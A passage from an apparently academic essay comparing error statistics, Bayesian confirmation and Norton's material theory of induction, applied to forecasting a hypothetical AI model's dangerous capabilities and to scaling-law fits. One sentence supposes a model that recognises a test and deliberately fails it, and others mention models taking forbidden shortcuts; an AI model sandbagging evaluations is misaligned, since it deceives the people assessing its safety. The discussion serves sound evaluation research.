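Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, agrees that universal rules fail and that facts license inductions. But he thinks scientists also rely on theories, idealisations, purposes, and ethical, methodological and conceptual norms. In one of his examples, from the statistician David Freedman, an investigator finds that officers cited 17 of 100 probationers for violations. If the cases are independent, the standard error of that rate is 3.8 percentage points. If each citation makes the officers more likely to issue another, the standard error could be 5.8 points. Neither assumption is exactly true, and Reiss argues that whether one is good enough depends on the purpose of the inference.

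In his 2021 responses, Norton answers that an idealisation can license an inference if its falsity makes no difference to the conclusion. Cosmologists can treat matter as evenly spread through the universe when they calculate its past temperature, but not when they explain how galaxies formed, because galaxies grew from slight unevenness. Our purposes determine which question we ask, but whether the idealisation is close enough to the truth to answer it depends on the facts. This seems right. If Larkfield treats the gains between models as independent, it should check whether a realistic amount of dependence would move its estimate across the threshold.

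Reiss's argument about ethics comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis risks being wrong, so how much evidence she should require depends on how bad the error would be. Norton holds that values affect what we do with evidence, not how strongly it supports a claim. On this view, if Heron 2 has a 6 per cent probability of crossing the threshold, the harm that would follow doesn't change that figure, but it does affect whether Larkfield should accept the risk. If Larkfield reports only that the risk is "acceptable", outsiders can't tell whether they disagree with its evidence or its values.

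Reiss has a stronger case about methods. Classical statisticians consider the rule an experimenter used to decide when to stop collecting data, while Bayesians usually treat that rule as irrelevant. The two can agree on all the facts of an experiment and still draw different conclusions. Norton replies that those facts don't include any that would justify either method, and that there may be no such facts. But he doesn't identify a fact that would settle the dispute, so Larkfield would still have to choose a method without one.

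### A regularity that no known fact explains

Richard Dawid objects that some inductions are good even though no local fact licenses them. He takes his example from Norton's own *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction* (2010), which describes a frictionless dome with a point-like mass at rest on top. If the dome has the right shape, Newton's equations allow the mass to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, but they give no probabilities for these outcomes.

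In *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, Peden extends Dawid's case to 20,000 trials. In each trial, the mass stays at rest for 16.8 seconds and then slides. Surely we should expect the same next time, but the theory of the dome doesn't specify when the mass will move, so it seems to contain no fact that could license the prediction.

Norton answers that such a regular result might make us doubt that the theory is complete, and the new physics we adopted would then license the prediction. If we remained certain that the theory was complete, we should predict nothing, just as a gambler who is certain that a roulette wheel is fair should ignore a long run of black. Peden finds the comparison unconvincing because the gambler knows that each spin is independent of the others, while the theory of the dome gives no such information.

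Peden offers another defence of Norton's theory, based on a fact about samples. If the total number of trials is finite, more than 99 per cent of all possible sets of 20,000 trials will match the whole to within one percentage point. This gives us reason to think that the observed set is representative, unless we know something that undermines the inference, such as a bias in the choice of trials. Peden counts the fact about samples as local, because it depends on there being a finite population with that many trials. He also assumes that scientists already know which properties they can generalise, and admits that Norton's theory still lacks a full account of what can undermine such an inference.

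The argument is weak for a small number of models. If half of a large population of models were dangerous, only about two-thirds of the possible sets of ten would come within 10 percentage points of that share. Larkfield also knows that all its earlier models used at most 10²⁵ operations of compute. They were therefore not chosen from the whole range it wants to describe, which undermines the inference to Heron 2.

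## Where the three accounts disagree

All three accounts require something to connect Heron 1's result with Heron 2. Mayo asks for a linking claim that has passed a severe test, a Bayesian asks for a probability, and Norton asks for a fact. Some of their disagreements are about words. A Bayesian who calls a claim "well supported" means that the evidence has made it more probable, while Mayo means that someone has looked hard for errors in it and found none. Other disagreements could lead Larkfield to different decisions.

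| Question | Error statistics | Bayesian confirmation | Material theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What warrants the link between two models? | A severe test of the link | A probability that the models are alike | A fact about models of this kind |
| Does it matter how many similar models were dangerous? | Not to how well a test probed this one | Yes, it affects the prior probability | Only if some fact makes them a guide to this one |
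| Does it matter how the testers got their data? | Yes, if it changes the chance of error | Only if it changes how probable the data are on each hypothesis | It depends on the facts of the case |
| Does one standard of evidence apply everywhere? | Yes, severity | Yes, the rules of probability | No |

### Whether severity ignores base rates

Suppose Larkfield has a test that fails 95 per cent of dangerous models and passes 95 per cent of safe ones. A new model passes. A dangerous model would have failed with a probability of 0.95, so the claim that the new model is safe has a severity of 0.95.

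Suppose that 90 per cent of new models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 45 of the 900 dangerous ones and 95 of the 100 safe ones pass. The probability that a passing model is safe is therefore 95/140, or about 0.68. If only 10 per cent of new models were dangerous, that probability would be 0.99, but the severity would still be 0.95.

The share of dangerous models in the population is a *base rate*, and people who ignore it when they estimate a probability commit the *base-rate fallacy*. In 1997 the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson accused Mayo of this and called her reasoning "demonstrably unsound". His example was a disease that 99.9 per cent of a population has. Mayo's *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997) retells it with students, 99.9 per cent of whom are not ready for college. Students who are ready always pass an admissions test, and the others pass 5 per cent of the time. A student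 called Mary passes. Howson's calculation gives a probability of 98 per cent that she is not ready, and he takes her result to indicate that she is not.

Mayo replies that Howson's method would have classed Mary as unready whatever grade she got, so she had no chance to show that she was ready. His verdict also depends on where she lives, because if she came from a suburb where half the students are ready, the same grade would leave only a 5 per cent probability that she is unready. In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), Mayo calls the underlying mistake "fallacious probabilistic instantiation". If one student in 1,000 in a town is ready for college, it doesn't follow that the particular student we happened to pick has a probability of 0.001 of being ready. Spanos (2010) points out that frequentist testing attaches no probabilities to hypotheses, so it is not obvious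 that it can involve a fallacy about them.

Part of this dispute is verbal. Mary's pass raised the probability that she is ready from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, so a careful Bayesian would also count it as evidence that she is ready, though not enough to make her readiness probable. The rest of the dispute is about which figure people should care about. The philosopher Peter Achinstein grants that Mayo has found a fallacy, but says it is a fallacy only for frequentists. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, concludes that Howson misunderstood classical statistics and that Achinstein's version relies on largely undefended assumptions about what we care about. But Dethier thinks Mayo's own case is no more decisive and is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already sympathise with her.

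Mayo's answer is weaker when the population is "models like this one" and the model does not exist yet. Mary was either ready or not before she sat the test, but whether Heron 2 will be dangerous may depend partly on chance events in its training, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. Mayo leaves room for such cases in a footnote, where she allows that a hypothesis about Mary might have a legitimate prior probability, perhaps because of the genetic and environmental factors that determine whether she is ready. If a training procedure produces dangerous models 90 per cent of the time, and Larkfield is about to run it again unchanged, then 0.9 is a probability in the frequentist's own sense, and she has no reason to ignore it.

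The harder problem is to find the right population and measure its base rate. Heron 2 will be a language model, a Heron model and a model made with 10²⁶ operations, and these groups may have very different base rates. Larkfield has never tested a Heron model made with that many operations. Even a suitable group may have too few models to measure its base rate precisely. If nine of ten earlier models were dangerous, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 55 to 99.7 per cent. Across that interval, the probability that the next model is safe if it passes falls from 0.94 to 0.05.

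The usefulness of Howson's calculation also depends on who is asking. Mayo accepts that it might suit someone who bets repeatedly on students from the same population. A regulator who approves hundreds of models is in that position, because approving all 140 models that pass would release 45 dangerous ones. Larkfield's engineers, who want to know about one model, would learn more from a second test. If the model also passed an independent test with the same error rates, the probability that it is safe would rise from 0.68 to 0.98, and the severity of the claim from 0.95 to 0.998. The two sides would then have little to disagree about in practice, provided that the second test doesn't tend to miss the same dangers as the first.

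### Whether there can be evidence without a test

Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, criticises what she calls logics of evidential relationship. These measure how well a statement of the evidence supports a hypothesis, and Bayesian confirmation is the leading example. Mayo also wants to know how often the procedure would have produced such a good fit if the hypothesis were false. Many Bayesians think this frequency is irrelevant once the data are in, because they accept the *likelihood principle*, according to which all the evidence that data provide about a hypothesis lies in how probable the observed data are under that hypothesis and its rivals.

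Heron 1's 4 successes in 40 break-ins illustrate the difference. If Larkfield planned to run exactly 40, the claim that Heron 1's success rate is below 20 per cent has a severity of 0.92. If Larkfield instead planned to stop at the fourth success, which happened to come in the fortieth break-in, the severity is 0.97, because a worse result would then be a fourth success that came sooner. A Bayesian would draw the same conclusion in both cases, so the accounts disagree even though the two severities are close here.

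Bayesians and error statisticians disagree less about selective reporting than it seems. Mayo quotes Howson and his co-author Peter Urbach, who wrote that how people came to accept the evidence is irrelevant to the Bayesian theory. But a Bayesian who knows that Larkfield published the best of three sets of chemistry tasks can include that fact in the evidence. A clean result on a single planned set of 100 tasks is 19 times as probable if the success rate is 0.1 per cent as if it is 3 per cent. For at least one clean set out of three, the ratio is only 7, so the Bayesian needs to know about the other two sets, just as an error statistician does.

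Mayo's 2025 paper is about *Bayes factors*, which many reformers recommend in place of significance tests. A Bayes factor is

p(x | H₁) / p(x | H₀),

or how many times more probable the data x are on one hypothesis than on another. By a common convention, a factor above 10 is strong evidence for H₁ and a factor above 100 is extreme evidence. Mayo objects that the two hypotheses need not cover all the possibilities. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the Bayes factor in favour of "90 per cent of swans are white" is infinite. But the swan does hardly anything to rule out 30 per cent or 60 per cent.

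Larkfield could make the same mistake about Heron 2. If the scores of its earlier models rise steadily with compute, they may be thousands of times as probable under steady growth in skill as under the hypothesis that compute makes no difference. But they are just as probable if skill grows steadily up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then jumps, so the Bayes factor between steady growth and the jump is 1. Mayo is criticizing Bayes factor tests, not Bayesian inference in general, and a Bayesian can avoid the mistake by giving the jump its own prior probability. No result from the smaller models will then change the odds between the two hypotheses, so neither the Bayesian nor Mayo can learn anything about the jump from them. Mayo objects that the Bayesian's use of a probability, where she would have an untested assumption, may hide this. She writes that if Howson told her his degree of belief, she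 would want to know whether it was warranted.

Bayes factors can also make it too easy to conclude that nothing has changed between two models. Mayo criticises a common method that gives a large prior probability to "no difference" and spreads the rest over a wide range of differences. Suppose Heron 1 takes forbidden shortcuts in exactly 1 per cent of tasks, and Heron Desk takes them in 125 tasks out of 10,000. If the rate were still 1 per cent, the chance of a count of 125 or more would be less than 1 per cent. But if every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally probable under the rival hypothesis, the Bayes factor is 19 to 1 in favour of no change, because nearly all of those rates make a count of 125 practically impossible. If the rival covers only rates from 0 to 2 per cent, the factor is 2.6 to 1 against no change. Larkfield could avoid the problem by estimating the new rate, which is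 close to 1.25 per cent on either account.

### A Bayesian version of severity

Mayo was replying to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who wrote *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022). They agree that the severity of a test doesn't change the Bayes factor, but they think severity matters earlier, when researchers choose their hypotheses and design the experiment. A specific hypothesis is easier to refute, and it gains more support if its predictions come true.

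In their example, researchers compare two treatments for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Under a vague hypothesis, the first treatment's success rate is below 50 per cent and the second's is above 50 per cent. Under a specific one, the rates are 20 to 30 per cent and 70 to 80 per cent. Suppose a quarter of the patients recover with the first treatment and three-quarters with the second, which fits both hypotheses. With only four patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis is 4.4, measured against a model that allows any two rates. With twenty patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis is only 3.9.

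Van Dongen and colleagues also want researchers to work out in advance how often an experiment would mislead them. They consider a study with 36 people in each of two groups, whose true averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. Such a study would wrongly point towards no difference 9.6 per cent of the time and be inconclusive 55 per cent of the time, so they conclude that it is not a severe test.

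Larkfield could follow this advice by predicting that Heron 2 will succeed in 12 to 16 of the break-ins, rather than in fewer than 20. But safety thresholds are usually upper bounds, which are vague in this sense. A claim that the success rate is below 50 per cent covers half of all possible rates. If all rates were equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor for the claim, measured against the whole range, could never exceed 2. Larkfield would do better to compare the claim with its denial, as Mayo recommends.

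Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's measure of severity does not account for what is normal. In an example they take from her, a water plant's cooling system discharges water into the surrounding ecosystem, normally at about 150°F, and 153°F would be an emergency. The average of 100 measurements is 152°F, with a standard error of 1°F, so the claim that the true temperature is above 153°F has a severity of only 0.16. The severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100°F, though Van Dongen and colleagues think an average of 152°F would then clearly call for action.

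Mayo answers that if the water were normally at 100, a reading so far above that would make her suspect the thermometer. She adds that inferring a temperature above 153 from such a reading is a procedure that errs up to 84 per cent of the time. Both sides can be right, because the decision to act doesn't require evidence that the water is above 153. The claim that it is below 153 has a severity of only 0.84, which may be too low when the harm would be great. Similarly, if Heron 2 scored just under the threshold, Larkfield would have no good evidence that Heron 2's true rate was either above or below it.

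Van Dongen and colleagues restate Mayo's principle in Bayesian terms: we have evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor is high enough and the experiment had a low probability of misleading us if the claim's competitor were true. Mayo replies that a claim can be false without that competitor being true. She also argues that if the Bayes factor contains all the evidence, the second condition can't affect that evidence. This seems right as a criticism of the restatement, but it is less damaging to the practice van Dongen and colleagues recommend, because a regulator could require a well-designed test beforehand and still use a Bayes factor to assess the result.

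### Whether severity is itself a universal rule

Norton thinks Mayo and the Bayesians both make the mistake of looking for one standard of evidence that applies everywhere. *A Little Survey of Induction* (Norton 2003) sorts theories of induction into three families and places Mayo's in the one that treats a hypothesis's ability to imply the evidence as a sign of its truth. That idea alone supports too many hypotheses, and Norton treats severity as one way to restrict it.

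Norton agrees that passing a severe test is a strong reason to accept a hypothesis, but he attributes the strength of that reason to the facts that make the test severe. If a lamp works again after you replace the bulb, the old bulb had probably burnt out, because we know from experience with lamps that replacing a bulb rarely cures any other fault. Norton makes a similar point about Bayes' theorem, which supports few conclusions without prior probabilities and likelihoods, and those numbers can contain a great deal of information about the particular subject.

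Every method of induction can also fail in the wrong circumstances. *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* (Norton, 2019) gives examples including a resentful laboratory assistant who suppresses data and a loose cable that helped to mislead physicists into reporting faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011. A model that recognised a test and deliberately failed it would be much like the assistant. Larkfield's test may catch 95 per cent of dangerous models that try their best and none of those that don't, and Larkfield cannot use any rule of inference to determine which kind of model it has.

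Mayo could reply that she already takes such facts into account, since the severity of a clean result on 100 chemistry tasks fell from 0.95 to 0.46 when the tasks were only 20 problems in five wordings each. The psychologist Brian Haig, in his contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), makes this a central difference between Mayo and the Bayesians. On his reading, she denies that evidence and hypothesis are linked by one universal logical relation, and judges each case by the hypothesis and how researchers produced and analysed the data.

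The severity requirement helps Larkfield decide which facts to look for, namely those that affect whether a test would expose an error. This is so even if, as Norton might answer, the facts alone then warrant the claim. Norton also lists "rules of severe testing" among the rules that lead to a regress. This is a weak objection to Mayo's practice, because she checks the assumptions of a particular test with further tests, much as Norton supports one fact with others.

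Norton's and Mayo's accounts do disagree about whether a fact that nobody has checked can support an inference. Suppose skill at break-ins does rise smoothly with compute, but Larkfield has only assumed so. On Norton's account, Larkfield's inference about Heron 2 is good, although Larkfield doesn't know that it is. On Mayo's account, Larkfield has no good evidence for its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. The difference matters little in practice to a regulator, who can't rely on a fact nobody knows. Both philosophers would tell the regulator to ask for evidence that the rise is smooth.

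### Empirical questions behind the disputes

Much of the disagreement among the three accounts would matter less if people knew more about how AI models resemble each other. Developers could gather useful evidence by writing down their predictions before testing each new model. An error statistician could use the share of failed predictions to estimate how often the method errs, and a Bayesian could use it to estimate how strongly successive models are linked. Norton would treat a long run of successes as a reason to look for the fact that explains them, and the failures might show where that fact stops holding.

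Such a record would help most if it covered large increases in scale and changes of method, where a base rate from older models is least reliable. It would also have to separate different kinds of claim, because training loss may follow a regular formula across many model sizes while skill at break-ins does not. Even if abilities prove predictable from loss or past trends, a model's tendency to take forbidden shortcuts may not be, because brief retraining can change it.

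Researchers would also need to check whether their tests miss the same abilities in successive models. If poor prompts hide the same skill in Heron 1 and Heron 2, Heron 2 will score low as predicted, and Larkfield will count the prediction as a success.

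## Scaling laws for training loss as auxiliary hypotheses

Developers have come closest to keeping such a record for training loss. Several have used scaling laws fitted to smaller models to forecast a large model's loss, before or early in its training, and later published the result. Such a law could be the premise that links Heron 1 to Heron 2, at least for claims about loss.

### The formula and two predictions

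The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. N is the number of parameters (in practice, the model's weights), and D is the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training run. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text isn't fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the size term.

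To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used an algorithm to search for the constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses. They measured closeness with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of a few odd runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later re-estimated the constants from 240 of these runs:

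L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, this gives

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53.

For a large one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97.

A loss of L means that the model gives the token that comes next a probability of e^(−L), as a geometric mean. This probability is about 8 per cent for the small model and about 14 per cent for the large one, and a perfect predictor would reach 16 per cent. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so training the large model takes 4,900 times the compute of the small one.

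### Duhem's problem

Suppose Larkfield has trained a series of small Heron models and fitted the formula to their losses. It plans to give Heron 2 about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which uses up its 10²⁶ operations at 20 tokens per parameter. If the fit produced the constants above, Larkfield could argue as follows:

1. The small models had these losses.
2. The losses of all Heron models follow the fitted formula.
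3. Therefore, Heron 2's loss will be about 1.88.

The formula is an auxiliary hypothesis that depends on other assumptions. Larkfield assumes that Heron 2 will train on the same kind of text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that changes in the data or the training method can change the curve itself. Larkfield also assumes that its engineers will choose good *hyperparameters*, the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Finally, it assumes that the loss will be measured the same way each time.

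Suppose Heron 2's loss is 1.95. The formula may be wrong at this scale, the engineers may have set the learning rate badly, or the test text may be harder than before. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is false.

A successful prediction raises the same difficulty, because two errors can cancel. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats a scaling law as a straight line through the logarithms of scale and loss, so the forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements. Suppose Larkfield has five small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and forecasts the loss of a model with 100 times the compute of the largest. The weights, from smallest to largest, are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If bad tuning raises the smallest model's loss by 1 per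 cent, the line becomes steeper and the forecast falls by 0.6 per cent. If the new model's text is also slightly easier, its loss may match the forecast even though two of Larkfield's assumptions are false.

Error statisticians respond to Duhem's problem by separately testing the assumptions that might be at fault. Larkfield could retrain a small model with a different learning rate, or score Heron 1 again on the new test text. When a forecast succeeds, the only assumptions that have passed a test are those that would probably have caused a miss if they had been false.

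A scaling law usually describes the loss at the best hyperparameters, so engineers can always blame poor tuning of a large model when its loss is higher than forecast, but not when it is lower.

### Two laws that gave different advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

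Hoffmann and colleagues attributed most of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' experimental set-up. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a training run, and a run that stops before the rate has come down ends with a higher loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the advice to put most new compute into larger models. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows.

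The two laws gave different predictions for a model that nobody had trained, so training it could settle the dispute. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much data, would perform better for the same compute. They trained this model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. Its training compute was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets in one of their earlier sets of experiments. If Kaplan and colleagues' advice had been right, Chinchilla would probably have done worse than Gopher, so the comparison was a severe test of the claim that developers were making their models too large for their data.

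Chinchilla was a much weaker test of why the earlier law had failed. In 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced the earlier law and traced its difference from Hoffmann and colleagues' law to three other features of the set-up: how the researchers counted the compute in a model's last layer, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they retuned the settings for each model size. After correcting these, Porian and colleagues got the same law as Hoffmann and colleagues without carefully lowering the learning rate in each run. Chinchilla's success had shown that at least one of the earlier assumptions was wrong, but not which one.

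### The replication

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best balance of model size and training data. They described the best number of parameters as growing in proportion to C^a, where C is compute. Two of the methods gave values of a close to 0.50. The third used the five-constant formula, in which a = β/(α + β), and gave about 0.454, with a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

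Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of each run from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. Their fit gave a = 0.51, with a standard error of 0.018. This implies an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

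One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it. The resulting numbers were so small that the search stopped before it had found the best constants. It also stopped early each time the researchers refitted the formula to resampled data to see how much the constants varied, so the constants hardly moved and the interval came out far too narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) separately reconstructs the data from the graph and also reports an interval more than 40 times wider than the published one, around a central value of 0.50.

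The advice to increase model size and data equally therefore still held, but the published constants would have given a different prediction of a larger model's loss. The table compares the two sets of constants, assuming Larkfield uses the same kind of text and 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss with the original constants | Loss with the re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
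| Small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Heron 1 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| Heron 2 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The two formulas' predictions agree for the small model and diverge as the models grow. The re-estimated constants fit the full set of 240 runs much better, but a developer who checked only a model about the size of the smallest in the table could not have told the two formulas apart.

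Chinchilla's success did not expose the mistake either. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at that scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their other two methods. Chinchilla was therefore a test of the balance of size and data that those methods recommended, and the faulty constants went uncorrected for two years.

Larkfield would be less exposed to such a mistake if it measured Heron 1's loss and used the formula only to predict the change from Heron 1 to Heron 2. The formula predicts a fall of 0.044 with the original constants and 0.032 with the re-estimated ones. If Heron 1's measured loss is 1.91, the two forecasts for Heron 2 are 1.87 and 1.88, which differ much less than those in the last row of the table.

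### Forecasts that developers fixed in advance

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes the most famous forecast from a scaling law. Its researchers fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal OpenAI codebase that was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

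This forecast extrapolated further than any other described here, and it could have failed. But OpenAI published the forecast and the result together, and it did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers considered other formulas, or how much the predictions would have differed. They have to trust OpenAI's account of the procedure, and Mayo's audit is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

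Marin, a project that trains models in public, has published forecasts in advance. Its description of one model in the Delphi series, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that the project forecast the final loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2 per cent. That model had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ operations, 300 times as many as the forecast required.

An error of 0.2 per cent may be less impressive than it sounds, because losses change slowly. Between Heron 1 and Heron 2 the re-estimated formula predicts a fall of only 1.7 per cent, so a prediction that ten times the compute would have no effect would be wrong by less than 2 per cent. Over the range of Delphi's forecast, the same constants give a fall of about 16 per cent, so a prediction of no change would be far too high, though the constants are only a rough guide because Delphi used different text. A rival formula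 with no floor, E, that matched the Chinchilla formula at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations would predict a loss about 15 per cent too low at 10²³. Delphi's result is therefore strong evidence against both rivals.

The forecast also depended on Delphi's recipe, which determines the model's shape, learning rate and other settings for each amount of compute. A bad rule for the learning rate would probably have raised the large model's loss above the forecast. The forecast's success therefore supports the formula and the recipe together, and another developer who uses the formula with a different recipe can't expect the same accuracy.

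Marin's next forecast was too high, which poor tuning of the large model can't explain. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the project predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and the actual loss was lower. It was a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters (16 billion, in this case) for each token. The small runs may have been badly tuned, or the formula may have been wrong at that scale. Engineers welcome a loss below the forecast, but anyone who relies on the forecast to put an upper limit on what a model will be able to do should find it more worrying than a loss above the forecast, since a lower loss usually goes with greater ability.

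The same approach has worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law fitted to models trained on particle-physics data, each with less than 10¹⁹ operations. The researchers then trained five more models, using up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The law's largest prediction error was 0.66 per cent, and the average was 0.26 per cent.

A more demanding comparison began in August 2026, while Marin was training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, froze a forecast when the run was about 4 per cent complete. They made it with a general-purpose program for predicting from tables of numbers, using the records of four smaller models and five early measurements from the large one. The comparison was with Marin's own scaling law, fitted to the same four smaller models. Over the next 14 measurements,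 up to about 15 per cent of the run, Li and Liu's forecast missed by an average of 0.022 and Marin's law by 0.058. Without the early measurements, Li and Liu's method missed by 0.079, worse than Marin's law.

The difference therefore came from the early measurements rather than the choice of method. This supports Steel's answer to the extrapolator's circle, which is that a little knowledge of the target can make a stand-in much more useful. Larkfield could do the same by revising its forecast for Heron 2 after the first few per cent of training. It would then have a better estimate in time to stop the run before most of the training was done.

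### Curves that part beyond the data

When developers have not fixed a forecast in advance, researchers can imitate one by holding out the largest models from an old set of runs, fitting a law to the rest and checking its predictions. Li and Maddison (2026) did this with the Chinchilla data in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. The five-constant formula fitted the complete set well. But when they fitted it only to runs that used less compute, leaving a 50-fold gap in compute before the held-out runs, its predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the gap grew. Their own formula, which also accounts for the number of tokens in each training step, did better in tests at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs.

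A good fit to all the data was poor evidence that the formula would extrapolate. The fitting algorithm set the constants to match those runs, so the fit would probably have been good even if the formula was wrong about larger models.

Other formulas also beat the standard one on held-out runs. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two kinds of curve to the 221 Chinchilla runs with at most 4 billion parameters and compared their predictions for the larger models. The average error was 1.34 per cent for a power law and 0.79 per cent for a quadratic curve in the logarithms of size and data. The quadratic curve cannot be expected to hold at every scale, because its predicted loss would eventually rise as models grew, so its smaller error over this limited range does not show that it is the right curve to extrapolate.

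In *Skaling* (2026), a formula that lets model size and data interact had an average error of 0.60 per cent on 112 high-compute runs from another collection. The standard formula's average error was 3.9 times as large. The standard formula was least accurate for models with a near-optimal balance of size and data, where its error was 3.47 per cent. These are the models whose loss a developer with a fixed budget would most want to predict.

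All these comparisons are weaker tests than Delphi's forecast, because the researchers already had the results when they designed their formulas. Someone who tries many formulas and reports the one that best predicts the hidden runs has in effect fitted those runs too. The comparisons do show that the usual formula has serious rivals and is not always the best.

Even a single formula, fitted to the same runs, can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data. For each set, they then looked for other values of the formula's five constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the set. Under the most pessimistic alternative, a developer would need 14 to 146 times as much compute to reach a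 given loss as under the most optimistic, depending on the set.

This is partly because the standard search often stops short of the best fit. On the four sets, the fits it found had misfits between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. But better searching does not always remove the ambiguity. On an artificial set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits were within 1 per cent of the best possible misfit, although their compute figures differed by a factor of 75. A curve with a low floor and a slow decline can look almost the same as one with a higher floor and a faster decline until the models become much larger.

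These huge ratios are consistent with forecasts that miss the loss by less than 1 per cent, because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. With the re-estimated constants, lowering Heron 1's loss by 1 per cent would take about 3.5 times as much compute. Larkfield could therefore predict Heron 2's loss to within 1 per cent and still misjudge its progress by the equivalent of a 3.5-fold error in compute.

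Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from fits that are nearly as good as the best one, and they supply an algorithm guaranteed to find this range. An error statistician can use the range to see which claims about a larger model the small runs have tested. If some nearly optimal fits predict a loss of 1.85 for Heron 2 and others predict 1.90, the claim that the loss will stay above 1.87 has not passed a severe test, even if the best fit predicts 1.88.

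How far a scaling law can be extrapolated also depends on the largest model used to fit it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a forecasting procedure on the Delphi models, hiding different numbers of the larger ones. When enough of them were hidden, the law relating compute to prediction error became inaccurate, although Delphi's own forecast from the same series had succeeded. The relation was also much less regular for post-trained model families. This matters to Larkfield because the Heron 2 that attempts break-ins will be post-trained.

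Larkfield is in a fairly strong position to forecast pretraining loss alone. It needs to extrapolate by a factor of ten from Heron 1, its largest tested model, while the forecasts for Delphi and the particle-physics models succeeded over factors of about 100 to 300. But those successes came from other recipes and, in Delphi's case, from a model with a thousandth of Heron 2's compute. Larkfield could add a test of its own by fitting the law to the smaller Heron models alone and checking the prediction for Heron 1. If it chose the formula before looking at Heron 1's loss, a close match would mean that the law and the recipe had passed a reasonably severe test over the previous tenfold step.

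### Whether a scaling law is a licensing fact

On Norton's account, "the losses of Heron models follow this curve" would license Larkfield's forecast if it were true of models as large as Heron 2, but that is hard to know. Chemists know that samples of an element generally have the same properties, and they know why. Researchers have something like this general knowledge about scaling laws, but they know much less about why the laws hold.

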